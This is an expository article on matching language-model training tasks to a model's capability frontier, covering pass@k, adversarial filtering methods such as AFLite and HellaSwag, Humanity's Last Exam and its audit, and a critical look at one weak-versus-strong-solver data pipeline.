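# Calibrating training-task difficulty to a model's capability frontier

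## What it means for a task to be at the edge of a model's ability

Calibrating training-task difficulty means matching a language model's training tasks to what the model can currently do. Developers now use other language models to write these tasks in bulk, each with an answer key or a set of tests. Many of the tasks are too easy to teach the model anything, or so hard or badly posed that it makes no progress on them. The useful ones are at what researchers call the model's capability frontier, which consists of tasks the model solves only sometimes or only with help.

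*Expanding the Capability Frontier of LLM Agents with ZPD-Guided Data Synthesis* (Chen, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an exam generated from 30,000 scientific papers from 2023 to 2025. A question entered the exam only if DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, got it wrong in three attempts from memory and then got it right consistently over three attempts with tools such as web search and a Python interpreter. One question asks how deep to place geogrid, a plastic mesh that strengthens sand, so that a test pile in loose sand best resists an upward pull. The pile is 48 mm thick, and its buried length is 7.5 times its thickness. The answer key gives 216 mm, which is 4.5 times the pile's thickness, so solving the question probably requires finding a paper that reports the best depth as a ratio and then multiplying.

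Only DeepSeek-R1's failures determined which questions were included, but other models also did poorly without tools. Nine models from 2024 and 2025 scored between 4.8% and 11.3%. With tools, GPT-4o rose from 4.8% to 51.3% and Claude 4 Sonnet from 6.0% to 86.6%, so the same kind of help improved Claude 4 Sonnet's score much more.

What a model can answer from memory also changes with each new generation of training data. On BrowseComp, a web-search benchmark from 2025, the model MiniMax M2.5 could answer 44.5% of the questions without tools, given four attempts at each. For *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), annotators wrote 335 new questions that depend on obscure facts from the preceding 90 days. Eleven models scored below 2% on these from memory, and between 28% and 43% with search, page visits and a code sandbox. Human searchers solved about the same share of both question sets (30% and 31%), which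 suggests that the new questions are no harder to research and that the models could no longer rely on what they already knew. Whether a task is at a model's frontier therefore depends on the model, its tools and the date.

### Agents, tools, trajectories and verifiers

An agent is a language model inside a program that lets it act over many steps. The model writes a request, the program carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model decides what to do next. Anthropic's January 2026 guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this program the harness. Any test of an agent measures the harness and the model together.

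A tool is anything the model can call on in this way. Chen and colleagues gave their agents four: a web search that returns titles, snippets and addresses; a search of Google Scholar; a browser that fetches a page and has a second model extract whatever the agent asked for; and a sandbox that runs Python code. Access to tools does not by itself improve a model's answers. *LiveBrowseComp* reports an experiment that left the search function working but removed every document that supported the right answer. Six models that had averaged 26.1% from memory averaged 6.2% under these conditions, because fruitless searching drew them away from answers they could have given unaided.

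A trajectory, or transcript, is the full record of one attempt at a task. It typically contains the task instruction, the agent's commentary, its tool calls and what the tools returned. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute have analysed almost 6,400 trajectories, looking for patterns of behaviour and failure that can't be seen in an average score.

A short trajectory from Chen and colleagues is an example of such a record. The task describes a 68-year-old with a painful, swollen ankle. X-rays show nothing acute, the joint fluid is clean, and the patient gets worse on prednisone, a steroid. In the first round, the agent notes that the worsening is odd and might point to an infection, and it sends three queries to Google Scholar. The results indicate that some infections can leave joint fluid looking clean, so the agent sends four narrower queries in the second round. In the third,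 it answers chronic osteomyelitis, a lasting bone infection, which matches the answer key.

A verifier decides whether an attempt succeeded. For a programming task, it is usually a set of tests that run the agent's code, and for a short written answer, it is often another language model acting as judge. The judge in Chen and colleagues' evaluations extracts the final answer and compares it with the answer key, allowing a small margin of error for numbers. Its instructions forbid it to solve the problem itself or argue for a different answer, so if the key is wrong, the verdict will be wrong too. Tests can also misjudge a good attempt. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result, but failed the test as written.

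### Pass rate and pass@k

Language models choose their words partly at random, so two attempts at the same task can end differently. The pass rate of a solver on a task is the share of independent attempts that succeed. A related measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the pass rate is p and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a solver that succeeds in 2 out of 10 attempts has a true pass rate (pass@1) of 20%, its pass@3 is about 49% and its pass@8 is about 83%. It also has a 51% chance of failing three times in a row. DeepSeek-R1's three failures on the geogrid question are therefore good evidence that its unaided pass rate is low, but rather weak evidence that it is zero.

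Researchers usually average these figures over a whole set of tasks, which can hide large differences in difficulty between tasks. Chen and colleagues took a model they had already trained on their data and ran it eight times on each of 300 held-out tasks. Its pass@1 was 21.7% and its pass@8 was 40.7%. If every task had had a pass rate of 21.7%, pass@8 would have been about 86%. Instead, the model failed all eight attempts on about 59% of the tasks.

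A pass rate of zero is hard to interpret because the task may be too hard for the solver, or it may have no correct solution that the verifier would accept. Anthropic advises, for tests of the strongest models, that zero successes in many attempts most often mean the task is broken. This is one reason developers also run a strong solver, which is a more capable system, often with tools. If the strong solver succeeds even once, they know that the answer in the key can be reached. They take a weak solver's failure as evidence that the task is not trivial.

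### Two ways to train on a selected task

Once developers have chosen a task, they can use it in either of two ways, and the meaning of "too hard" depends on which.

In supervised fine-tuning on accepted trajectories, the learner (the model in training) imitates a teacher. The teacher attempts each task, the developers discard every attempt that the verifier marks as wrong, and the learner trains on the rest. The discarding gives the method its other name, rejection sampling. Chen and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.1 with tools as the teacher and Qwen3 models from Alibaba, much smaller, as learners. In each round of a trajectory the teacher writes a report that sums up the evidence so far and names the next action. Training minimises

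L(θ) = − Σᵢ Σⱼ log p_θ(rᵢ,ⱼ | qᵢ, rᵢ,ⱼ₋₁, oᵢ,ⱼ₋₁),

where θ stands for the learner's parameters, qᵢ is the task, rᵢ,ⱼ is the teacher's report in round j of trajectory i, and oᵢ,ⱼ₋₁ is what the tools returned in the round before. In words, the learner sees what the teacher had in front of it and becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote. The tool results are part of the input, but the sum leaves them out of what the learner has to predict. It learns to write queries and draw conclusions, and does not waste effort on reproducing web pages.

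Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model without a teacher's solution. The model attempts each task several times, a verifier scores the attempts by a fixed rule, and training makes the successful ones more probable. *Frontier Learning* (Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard algorithm as judging each attempt against the average for the group of attempts at the same task. If the model always or never solves a task, no attempt is better or worse than the average, so the attempts use compute without improving the model. The useful tasks are those the model can solve but not yet reliably. As the model improves, it will master these tasks, so a fixed pool becomes less useful over time.

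A learner whose own pass rate is zero can still train by imitating a teacher's solution, because the solution supplies a target for every word. The teacher needs to succeed only once. The learner may pick up a method that carries over to other tasks, or it may learn only what a good solution looks like. Since the acceptance step in this scheme checks the final answer, a trajectory that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning can get through and be imitated.

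Developers can also use the methods in sequence, with imitation first to lift the model's pass rate above zero and reinforcement learning afterwards. Chen and colleagues' model solves 21.7% of tasks on the first attempt and 40.7% within eight attempts. They suggest that reinforcement learning could build on the later successes, which account for about a fifth of the tasks, but the models they report on did not go through it.

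### The zone of proximal development

The idea that a learner gains most from what it can do only with help comes from the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky. In *The Problem of Teaching and Mental Development at School Age* (new English translation, 2017), he argued that teaching does not have to wait until a child's faculties have matured, and he looked instead at those still maturing. Vygotsky (1978), in the English collection *Mind in Society*, defined the zone of proximal development as the distance between what a child can solve alone and what the same child can solve with an adult's guidance or together with more capable peers. A paper by Chen and colleagues, first released in October 2025 as *AgentFrontier*, applies the term to tasks that one model fails and a stronger model with tools completes. The analogy is loose. A search engine supplies information but does not teach, and a model's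 parameters do not change while it searches. Vygotsky also compared the same child working alone and with help. The exam with the geogrid question does the same with DeepSeek-R1, but the training data come from comparing two different models, and a third model is trained on them. The strong solver's success on a task therefore does not show that the learner could complete it with help. Vygotsky's theory is a reason to try such tasks, but only experiments on language models can show whether they work.

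### Improvement or transmission

When a learner's scores rise after training on frontier tasks, it may have become better at reasoning and using tools in ways that extend to problems unlike those it trained on. Or it may have absorbed what the strong solver could already do, in which case task selection mainly served to identify which of the strong solver's abilities the learner lacked. It is natural to suspect the latter when the strong solver and the teacher are the same system, as in the work of Chen and colleagues, because every trajectory in the training set then records something that system could already do. Reinforcement learning removes the teacher's solutions, but if a strong solver still decides which tasks count as solvable, its limits continue to shape what the learner practises on.

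The central question about selecting tasks at the frontier is whether it improves the learner or only passes on the strong solver's abilities. If training only passes on those abilities, the learner's scores should level off near the strong solver's, and its gains should shrink towards zero when the strong solver is no better than the learner. If training does more, the learner should start solving tasks that the strong solver fails.

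## Adversarial filtering: removing what a model already solves

The simplest way to find tasks beyond a model's reach is to run the model on a pool of candidates and discard the ones it solves. Researchers call this adversarial filtering. Chen and colleagues filtered their exam this way, giving DeepSeek-R1 three attempts to answer each question from memory. The method predates language-model agents and was first used in language-understanding research to clean up test questions.

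### SWAG and HellaSwag

Many datasets of the 2010s shared a flaw. The people who wrote the wrong answers left stylistic traces in them, such as a typical length or a favourite word, and a model could score well by picking up these traces without understanding the question. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, tried to remove such traces automatically. Their dataset has 113,000 multiple-choice questions about what happens next in a video. In one of them a woman takes a seat at a piano on stage, and the right ending has her setting her fingers on the keys. The right endings come mostly from the videos' own captions. For the wrong ones, a language model wrote 1,023 candidates per question, and the filter chose among them by repeating three steps:

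1. Split the questions at random into 80% for training and 20% for testing, and train a classifier on the first part to tell real endings from generated ones.
2. In the test part, find the generated endings that the classifier scores below the real one. These are the easy ones.
3. For each question, replace two easy endings with unused candidates that the classifier scores higher, then start again with a new split.

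The classifier combined four small models that relied on surface features such as length, word choice and how predictable the text was. Its accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. Crowd workers then removed gibberish and checked that the real ending was among the best. People answered 88% of the finished questions correctly, while the best models of the time answered fewer than 60% correctly.

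BERT, a larger language model from Google, soon reached 86%. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) found that it did so largely by relying on style. BERT still scored 74.8% when it saw only the four endings without the context, and 60.4% when the words in each ending were also shuffled. They therefore rebuilt the dataset with a better text generator, OpenAI's GPT, and used BERT as the filter. On the 70,000 new questions, BERT scored 47.3% and people scored 95.6%.

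The high human score depended on a further round of checking. After filtering, people answered only 60% of the video questions correctly, because some of the machine-written endings were plausible. BERT had gotten these questions wrong for the same reason. Workers replaced the endings they found realistic, and human accuracy rose to 94%.

### AFLite, step by step

SWAG's procedure needs many machine-written alternatives and trains a new model in every round. *WINOGRANDE* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced a lighter version, AFLite, which only deletes items from an existing dataset. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) then gave AFLite a theoretical basis and tried it on several well-known datasets.

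The goal is to find a subset S of the dataset D, with at least n items, on which a simple classifier does as badly as possible:

minimise R(S) = E_T [accuracy on T of a classifier trained on S \ T], over all S ⊆ D with |S| ≥ n.

Here T is a randomly chosen part of S that the classifier does not see in training, and E_T is the average over many such choices. The classifier works from embeddings, which are the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent each item. Nobody can check every possible subset, so AFLite approximates the best one:

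1. Fine-tune a language model on a small part of the data and set that part aside. Use the model to compute an embedding for every other item, once.
2. Draw a random training set from these items, train a linear classifier on its embeddings, and let the classifier predict the answers to the items left out. Do this many times with different draws.
3. Give each item a predictability score, which is the share of its held-out predictions that were correct.
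4. Remove the k items with the highest scores, as long as their scores reach a threshold τ.
5. Go back to step 2 with the smaller dataset. Stop when fewer than k items reach the threshold, or when the dataset has shrunk to its target size.

The problems in WinoGrande ask which of two people or things a sentence refers to. Sakaguchi and colleagues fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on 6,000 problems and computed embeddings for the other 47,000. In each round they trained 64 classifiers on 10,000 problems each, then removed up to 500 of the highest-scoring problems with scores of at least 0.75. Each problem is held out from the training of about 50 of the 64 classifiers, and its score is the fraction of those that answer it correctly. A problem that 46 of 50 classifiers get right scores 0.92 and is probably removed at once. One that 40 get right scores 0.80, which is above the threshold,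 but it may fall outside the top 500. In that case the next round's classifiers score it again, without the deleted problems to learn from. A problem that 30 get right scores 0.60 and stays in the dataset.

AFLite removed a problem in which a monkey loves playing with balls but ignores blocks because it finds "them" exciting. A classifier can work out that "them" refers to the balls by matching the positive word "exciting" to the thing the monkey loves. In a problem that AFLite kept, Robert wakes at nine and Samuel at six, so "he" has less time to get ready for school. The tone of the words doesn't indicate whether "he" is Robert or Samuel. The filter kept 12,282 problems, roughly a quarter of those it started with.

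### Accuracy on the filtered data and elsewhere

Le Bras and colleagues ran AFLite on SNLI, a dataset in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. RoBERTa's accuracy dropped from 92.6% on the original data to 62.6% on the filtered data. Filtering cut the training set from 550,000 pairs to 92,000, but the smaller size explains little of the drop, since a random subset of the same size gave 88.3%. Repeated filtering also mattered, since RoBERTa scored 72.1% on the remaining data when the researchers removed the most predictable items in a single pass with a single model. Accuracy fell similarly on other datasets, including ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, where the best image classifier went from 84.4% to 63.5%.

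AFLite removed some SNLI examples that models could solve with shortcuts. A version of RoBERTa that saw only the second sentence of each pair, and so could beat chance only by using shortcuts, fell from 72.0% to 48.5% accuracy after filtering. But human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%.

Adversarial filtering is designed to lower scores on the filtered data, so low scores are poor evidence that the data has improved. A better test is whether a model trained on the remaining items does better on independently built datasets. The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy on several of these datasets after training on SNLI.

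| Test | All 550,000 pairs | Random 182,000 | 182,000 kept by AFLite |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, lexical overlap | 88.4% | 56.6% | 94.1% |
| HANS, subsequence | 28.2% | 19.6% | 46.3% |
| HANS, constituent | 21.7% | 13.8% | 38.5% |
| NLI Diagnostics, world knowledge | 51.8% | 56.4% | 53.9% |
| Stress tests, competence | 77.9% | 68.4% | 79.1% |
| Stress tests, noise | 79.8% | 78.6% | 79.5% |

The large gains are all on HANS, a test designed to catch models that rely on overlapping words and similar cues. Even these gains are noisy, with the 38.5% result having a standard deviation of 15 points over five training runs. On the other tests, the filtered data changed scores by a point or two, sometimes for the worse, and on world knowledge the random subset did best. The results for images were less favourable. On ImageNet-A, a set of unusual photographs, the best classifier scored 10.4% after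 training on the filtered 40% of ImageNet and 8.5% after training on a random 40%, but 20.6% after training on everything. The filter selected more useful images than random sampling did, but discarding the rest hurt accuracy more than the selection helped.

### Two aims in one procedure

Adversarial filtering removes shortcuts from a dataset, and it also makes the dataset hard for one particular model. In SWAG, these two effects were nearly the same. Its classifiers recognised little besides style, so the questions they solved probably had stylistic giveaways. AFLite uses RoBERTa embeddings, which capture a good deal of meaning, so a high predictability score may indicate either a shortcut or an easy question. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that AFLite may remove genuinely easy examples.

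They could separate the two only in data they had made themselves, because in a real dataset nobody knows in advance which items contain a shortcut. They generated points in concentric circles, which a straight line cannot separate, and gave 75% of the points an extra feature that revealed their class. In the version with the most widely separated circles, filtering reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 83.5% to 50.7%, which is close to guessing. The accuracy of a more flexible classifier that could learn the circles fell only from 97.0% to 90.7%.

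Developers who select training tasks for agents mostly care about the second aim, since a task the learner already solves reliably is of little use, whether the learner succeeds by skill or by a trick. Researchers first raised several of the objections to adversarial filtering about tests, so the objections need to be weighed again for training tasks.

### Bias against the filter model

A test built from one model's failures may be unfair to that model. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) applied AFLite to the test questions of four datasets, using each of 18 language models as the filter, and scored all 18 on the remaining questions. Stronger filters generally made the questions harder for every model. With the strongest filter, no model scored above 45% on one dataset where most had scored between 80%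 and 90% before filtering.

The ranking of the models, however, changed with the choice of filter. Nearly every model fell several places when the researchers used it as the filter, and none rose. Some of this instability is expected, because filtering squeezes the scores into a narrow band where a few lucky answers can change the order, but luck would not explain why the filter model so consistently ranked lower.

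*HellaSwag* is consistent with this pattern, even though BERT was the filter and still had the highest score. Zellers and colleagues compared BERT only with weaker models, the best of which was GPT at 41.7%, so BERT could have lost several points to the filter and kept its lead.

For training, bias against the filter model can be an advantage. If the filter model is also the learner, the developer wants a dataset full of tasks that expose its particular weaknesses. The bias becomes a problem when the two are different models, because some of the selected tasks may be hard for the filter model but easy for the learner.

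Phang and colleagues also found that people agreed less about the labels for questions that stronger filters kept. They saw this in two datasets where five people had labelled each question. The researchers could not tell whether such questions were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, which is a problem for both tests and training.

### Questions that people write to fool a model

Another way to get questions that a model fails is adversarial data collection, in which people write questions while the model answers them live. Experiments on this method are directly relevant to training.

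Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, randomly assigned crowd workers to write questions about short Wikipedia passages, either with a bonus for every question that fooled a model or with no model present. They then trained several models on equal numbers of questions from each group. Training on the adversarial questions usually helped on other adversarial tests, where RoBERTa scored 6 to 9 points higher than after training on ordinary questions, but it mostly hurt on a broader set of 12 datasets. BERT did significantly better on 9 of the 12 after training on ordinary questions, by more than 10 points on 6 of those 9.

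The experiment also isolated the effect of keeping only the questions that BERT failed. The researchers made two training sets from the questions written by workers who were trying to fool BERT, one of questions that fooled it and one of questions picked at random. The random set usually gave better results. On SQuAD, a standard reading test, BERT gave exactly the right answer 42.6% of the time after training on the questions that fooled it, 51.9% after the random ones and 56.4% after ordinary ones. Kaushik and colleagues point out that the bonus pushed workers towards certain kinds of question, such as those that need arithmetic. That cannot fully explain the gap, because the same workers wrote the random set. Wrong answer keys may have contributed, since a question with a wrong key is counted as fooling any model that answers it correctly, and other workers had checked only about a fifth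 of the questions.

Results were better when the model was updated during collection. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) collected questions on ten paragraphs of text over 20 rounds, retraining the model after each round on everything gathered so far. For comparison, they also ran 20 rounds with a fixed model and 20 with no model. At least three other workers labelled each question, and the researchers kept only those with near-complete agreement. For the first four rounds, questions collected without a model produced the most accurate learner. By the last round, the learner trained on questions collected with the updated model made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on questions collected without a model, on a test that experts had written without a model. The questions collected with the updated model were also more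 varied and more complex.

The gains did not extend far, as all the learners did about equally well on HANS and another outside test. Still, the filter changed as the learner did and people checked every label, unlike in the study by Kaushik and colleagues. Both differences matter when selecting training tasks.

These experiments all used models that are small by current standards, each trained for a narrow task, so the exact figures do not apply to today's agents. The method remained in use after the datasets became outdated. When models started scoring above 90% on general-knowledge exams, researchers began filtering expert-written questions to remove those the strongest available models could already answer.

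### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark of the same name, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built in this way. Nearly 1,000 experts wrote its 2,500 public questions, which cover over a hundred subjects. Contributors first had to submit each question to several leading models. If a model answered correctly, the system rejected the question. For multiple-choice questions, the models had to do worse on average than random guessing. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that stumped the models. Reviewers with graduate degrees then refined and approved questions over two rounds. The organisers paid $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

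At release, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0%. Phan and colleagues note that the scores are low partly by design, because the filter removed questions that existing models could answer. They attribute the few correct answers to randomness in model outputs and chose not to filter more strictly.

If a contributor made an honest mistake in the answer key, every model would have appeared to fail the question, and it would have gone on to the reviewers as an apparent success. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, February 2026) reports an audit of all 2,500 questions by subject experts, with models as a cross-check. The auditors passed 668 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many corrections affected only the worked solution, which is not used in scoring, and the uncertain questions are ones the auditors lacked the expertise to settle, so these figures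 do not mean that three quarters of the exam was wrong.

Many errors do still affect scores. On text-only questions where the auditors had changed the problem or the answer, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14.4% before correction to 52.5% after, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 7.9% to 47.5%. On the whole text-only exam, GPT-5.2 gained about 10 points, from 33.4% to 43.3%. If its accuracy on the unchanged questions stayed the same, these two gains imply that the auditors had changed the problem or answer in about a quarter of the text-only questions.

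One of the corrected questions concerns speculative decoding, in which a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. The solver must give the share of proposals that the target accepts when both are the same model. The answer in the original key was less than 1, because of tiny numerical differences between hardware operations. The theoretical answer is exactly 1, so a solver that understood the algorithm would have been marked wrong.

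After correction, all seven models in Zhai and colleagues' results scored higher on the changed questions than on the whole exam. This would be expected if many of these questions were never especially hard and had passed the filter because their answer keys were wrong. The auditors' use of models may also have biased some corrections towards answers that models tend to give, although human experts made the final decisions.

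### Hard tasks and broken tasks

Humanity's Last Exam had questions written by experts, two rounds of expert review and a public call for corrections, but many faulty questions still got through. Tasks that a language model writes in bulk usually get much less human attention, so the filter's tendency to keep faulty tasks matters more.

A failure looks the same whether the task is too hard or broken. More attempts by the same solver confirm that the pass rate is low but don't show why. A stronger filter model can raise the share of broken tasks in the remaining set, because it solves and removes more of the sound tasks but still fails tasks with wrong answer keys. Only a human expert or a solver stronger than the filter can show whether a remaining task is hard or broken.

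## Keeping tasks that a weak solver fails and a strong solver completes

Developers who generate thousands of tasks can't have an expert check each one, so many use a stronger solver instead. They run a weak and a strong solver on every candidate task and keep those that only the strong solver completes. Such a task shows a solver gap.

Chen and colleagues give the fullest published account of a pipeline built on a solver gap. Their first version, *AgentFrontier*, did not name the two solver models. The ICLR 2026 version names them and adds experiments on the pipeline's settings. The pipeline writes questions from documents, makes them harder, and then filters them.

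### Seed questions from three related texts

The pipeline starts from one million public documents. Qwen3-235B, a large model from Alibaba, strips out formatting and condenses long documents into short chunks. The pipeline then looks for groups of three chunks on the same theme, where every pair has a similarity score above 0.8. Checking every trio would take far too long, so the pipeline retrieves the 10 most similar chunks for each chunk and searches only among those. DeepSeek-R1 reads each group and writes a question with a short answer.

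Chen and colleagues use three texts because a question written from one document can often be answered by finding that document. They want questions that make an agent combine sources, which they call knowledge fusion. This stage doesn't check whether a question needs all three texts. When they classified 200 of the pipeline's questions by main difficulty, 27% required knowledge fusion and 39% required calculation or formal deduction. The rest required the solver to find a general principle or weigh conflicting evidence.

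### Making the questions harder

In the second stage, DeepSeek-R1 works as an agent with web search, Google Scholar, a browser and a Python sandbox. It rewrites each question and answer over many rounds, and each round starts from the result of the one before. The agent can choose from four operations:

- Knowledge expansion adds background that the agent has looked up.
- Conceptual abstraction asks for a principle or a less obvious relationship behind the facts.
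- Factual grounding checks the answer against several sources and adds precise names and figures.
- Computational formulation uses Python to turn the question into one that needs a calculation.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the process with a question about hip pain. In the seed question, a patient's pelvis drops to one side when they stand on one leg, and the solver must name the test that confirms weakness in the muscles responsible, which is the Trendelenburg test. After one rewrite, the question includes the angle of the drop and figures about the gluteus minimus, a hip muscle, and the solver must name the syndrome.

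The final version is a calculation. A 70 kg patient has a pelvic drop of 20 degrees. The gluteus minimus supplies 40% of the total turning force, and its complete paralysis raises the load on the joint by 65%. Normal stability takes 1,143 newtons, and every 15 degrees of drop corresponds to a 25% loss of force. The question asks how much of its nerve signal the muscle has lost. The solution takes two steps:

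loss of total force = (20 / 15) × 25% ≈ 33.3%

loss in the muscle = 33.3% / 40% ≈ 83.3%

The answer in the key is 83.3%, which doesn't depend on the patient's weight, the 1,143 newtons or the 65%. The agent used Python to compute the 1,143 newtons from the weight, so the tools contributed to the question, but a solver doesn't need them because the text gives every number required. The seed question tested whether a solver knew a clinical test, while the final question tests whether it can pick out four relevant numbers and apply a rule stated in the question. The final question is longer and more technical, but it isn't obviously a better test of research skill.

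On average, a candidate goes through 7.81 rounds of rewriting, with a maximum of 30. The agent's instructions require it to use tools for every new version, but it makes only about 3.5 tool calls per candidate, so it must have rewritten the question without looking anything up or running code in more than half of the rounds.

The paper gives two accounts of when the rewriting stops. According to the appendix, it stops as soon as DeepSeek-R1 without tools fails the question, or after 30 rounds. The printed algorithm runs a fixed number of rounds and tests DeepSeek-R1 only at the end. The average of 7.81 rounds fits the appendix better, since a fixed number of rounds would give a whole-number average. Stopping at the first failure leaves questions just beyond what DeepSeek-R1 can answer, while a fixed number of rounds would make some of them much harder.

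Stopping at the first failure also lets in some questions by luck. Suppose DeepSeek-R1 has an 80% chance of answering each new version correctly. The chance that it fails at least one of the first eight is 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%, even though it would usually get the failed version right. A fresh attempt at the filtering stage would catch most of these.

### The filter

In the third stage, DeepSeek-R1 attempts the question without tools, and GPT-4o compares its answer with the answer key. If DeepSeek-R1 is right, Chen and colleagues consider the question too easy and add it to a set of general-knowledge material. They use this set for continued pre-training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text before any fine-tuning on trajectories.

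If DeepSeek-R1 is wrong, the strong solver, DeepSeek-V3.1 with the same four tools, makes three attempts. Chen and colleagues consider DeepSeek-V3.1 better than DeepSeek-R1 at both reasoning and acting as an agent. If at least one attempt is correct, the question goes into the fine-tuning set. DeepSeek-V3.1 is also the teacher, so its correct solutions become the trajectories that the learner imitates. If all three attempts fail, the question goes to human reviewers and no model trains on it.

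Finally, the pipeline removes near-duplicates by discarding any new question whose similarity to an accepted question is 0.7 or higher. This removes about 30% of the questions. To justify the threshold, Chen and colleagues show two questions about a bicycle stunt in the film *Last Action Hero* that they consider different enough to keep. The pair's similarity score is 0.707, so the rule as written would discard one of them.

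The filter's main rule can be written as a probability. If the weak solver's pass rate on a task is w and the strong solver's is s, and the weak solver gets one attempt, then the chance that the task survives is

P(accept) = (1 − w) × (1 − (1 − s)³).

Suppose the filter keeps a task if the weak solver fails its one attempt and the strong solver succeeds at least once in three. A task that the weak solver completes half the time and the strong solver 90% of the time then has a 50% chance of acceptance. A task that the weak solver never completes and the strong solver completes 20% of the time has a 49% chance. The filter gives both the same label when it accepts them, although the first is a fairly easy task that the weak solver happened to fail and the second is near the limit of what the strong solver can do.

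### Yield and cost

Giving the strong solver more attempts increases the yield, but each extra attempt adds less. On a sample of 1,000 candidates, DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 29.5% with one attempt, 36.0% with two, 40.0% with three and 48.9% with eight. About half of the candidates were therefore still unsolved after eight attempts, whereas about 94% would have been solved if each had the same 29.5% chance of being solved on every attempt. Chen and colleagues chose three attempts because they judged that further gains didn't justify the expense.

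Elsewhere they report a yield of 33.1% for the same two solvers and the same three attempts. They don't explain the difference, but the figures may have different denominators. If DeepSeek-R1 answered about 17% of the hardened candidates correctly, and the sample of 1,000 contained only candidates it failed, a 40.0% yield on the remaining 83% would be about 33% of the total.

Either figure is high for a pipeline of this kind. *CalibForge* (2026), which describes a pipeline for command-line tasks, reports that only 19% of candidates showed the desired gap when first tested. All the candidates had already passed structural checks, and the system that built them had solved them.

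Chen and colleagues estimate that an accepted task costs $0.78. Hardening a candidate costs about $0.24 and verifying it costs about $0.18, mostly in fees for the models. Since only a third of the candidates pass, they divide the verification cost by 0.33:

$0.24 + $0.18 / 0.33 ≈ $0.78

The pipeline has to harden the rejected candidates too, however. It processes about three candidates for each one it accepts, so both costs should be divided by the yield:

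($0.24 + $0.18) / 0.33 ≈ $1.27

Even this figure may be too low. The $0.18 is based on three attempts taking 3.32 model calls in total, but in the training data a single successful trajectory averages 3.32 rounds, and each round needs a call. If the $0.18 covers only one attempt, three attempts cost $0.54 and an accepted task costs about $2.36. The estimate also has no separate entry for DeepSeek-R1's attempts as weak solver or for GPT-4o's judgements. These corrections don't change the economic case much, because Humanity's Last Exam paid at least $500 for each prize-winning question.

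Three attempts is also a sensible choice on price. At $0.06 per attempt, going from one attempt to three adds $0.12 to the cost of each candidate and 10.5 percentage points to the yield, or about $1.14 for each extra task. Going from three to eight adds $0.30 and 8.9 points, or about $3.40 for each extra task. The strong solver also rarely completes the tasks gained by going from three attempts to eight.

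### How wide the gap should be

Chen and colleagues tested three pairs of solvers on 1,000 hardened candidates. The original pair had DeepSeek-R1 without tools as the weak solver and DeepSeek-V3.1 with tools as the strong one. For a wider gap, they replaced the weak solver with Qwen3-30B, a smaller model. For a narrower gap, they used DeepSeek-R1 as both solvers and gave tools only to the strong one.

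| Gap | Weak solver, no tools | Strong solver, with tools | Yield | Average rounds | Average tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.1% | 3.32 | 2.32 |
| Wider | Qwen3-30B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 47.7% | 1.85 | 0.85 |
| Narrower | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 24.0% | 2.99 | 1.99 |

Compared with the original pair, the wider gap produced 44% more tasks, but their solutions were much shorter. The narrower gap produced 27% fewer tasks, with solutions nearly as long. Chen and colleagues conclude that the original pair offers the best balance, and that the simpler tasks from the wider gap would be less effective for training.

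The experiment did not test that last claim, because no model trained on the tasks from the wider or narrower gap. It measured only how many tasks survived and how long their solutions were. Chen and colleagues did find that training on the original selection gave better results than training on a random selection from the same pool, but this comparison doesn't show which gap is best. Solution length is also an imperfect measure of difficulty, since an agent may need many rounds to find a fact even if the reasoning afterward is simple. The solutions for the narrower gap also come from a different model, so part of the difference in length may be due to the model rather than the tasks.

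The drop from 3.32 rounds to 1.85 also looks too large. The original and wider gaps share a strong solver, and Qwen3-30B should fail nearly everything that DeepSeek-R1 fails. The wider gap should therefore keep almost all of the original tasks and add some easier ones. Suppose it kept all 331 original tasks at 3.32 rounds each, and the 146 added tasks took the minimum of one round each. The average would be

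(331 × 3.32 + 146 × 1) / 477 ≈ 2.6 rounds,

which is well above 1.85. The figures for the original pair match those for the full set of 12,000 training trajectories to the second decimal place, for rounds and for each of the four tools. They may have come from that set and not from the 1,000 candidates. Another possibility is that the researchers hardened the questions afresh for each weak solver, in which case rewriting would have stopped earlier with Qwen3-30B. In either case, the table doesn't isolate the effect of changing the weak solver.

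### Whose frontier the filter finds

The filter finds tasks just beyond DeepSeek-R1's ability, but Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and a version of Qwen3-30B, all much smaller models. If the purpose is to match tasks to the model being trained, that model is the natural weak solver. They set aside the configuration that came closest to this, which was the one with the wider gap between solvers.

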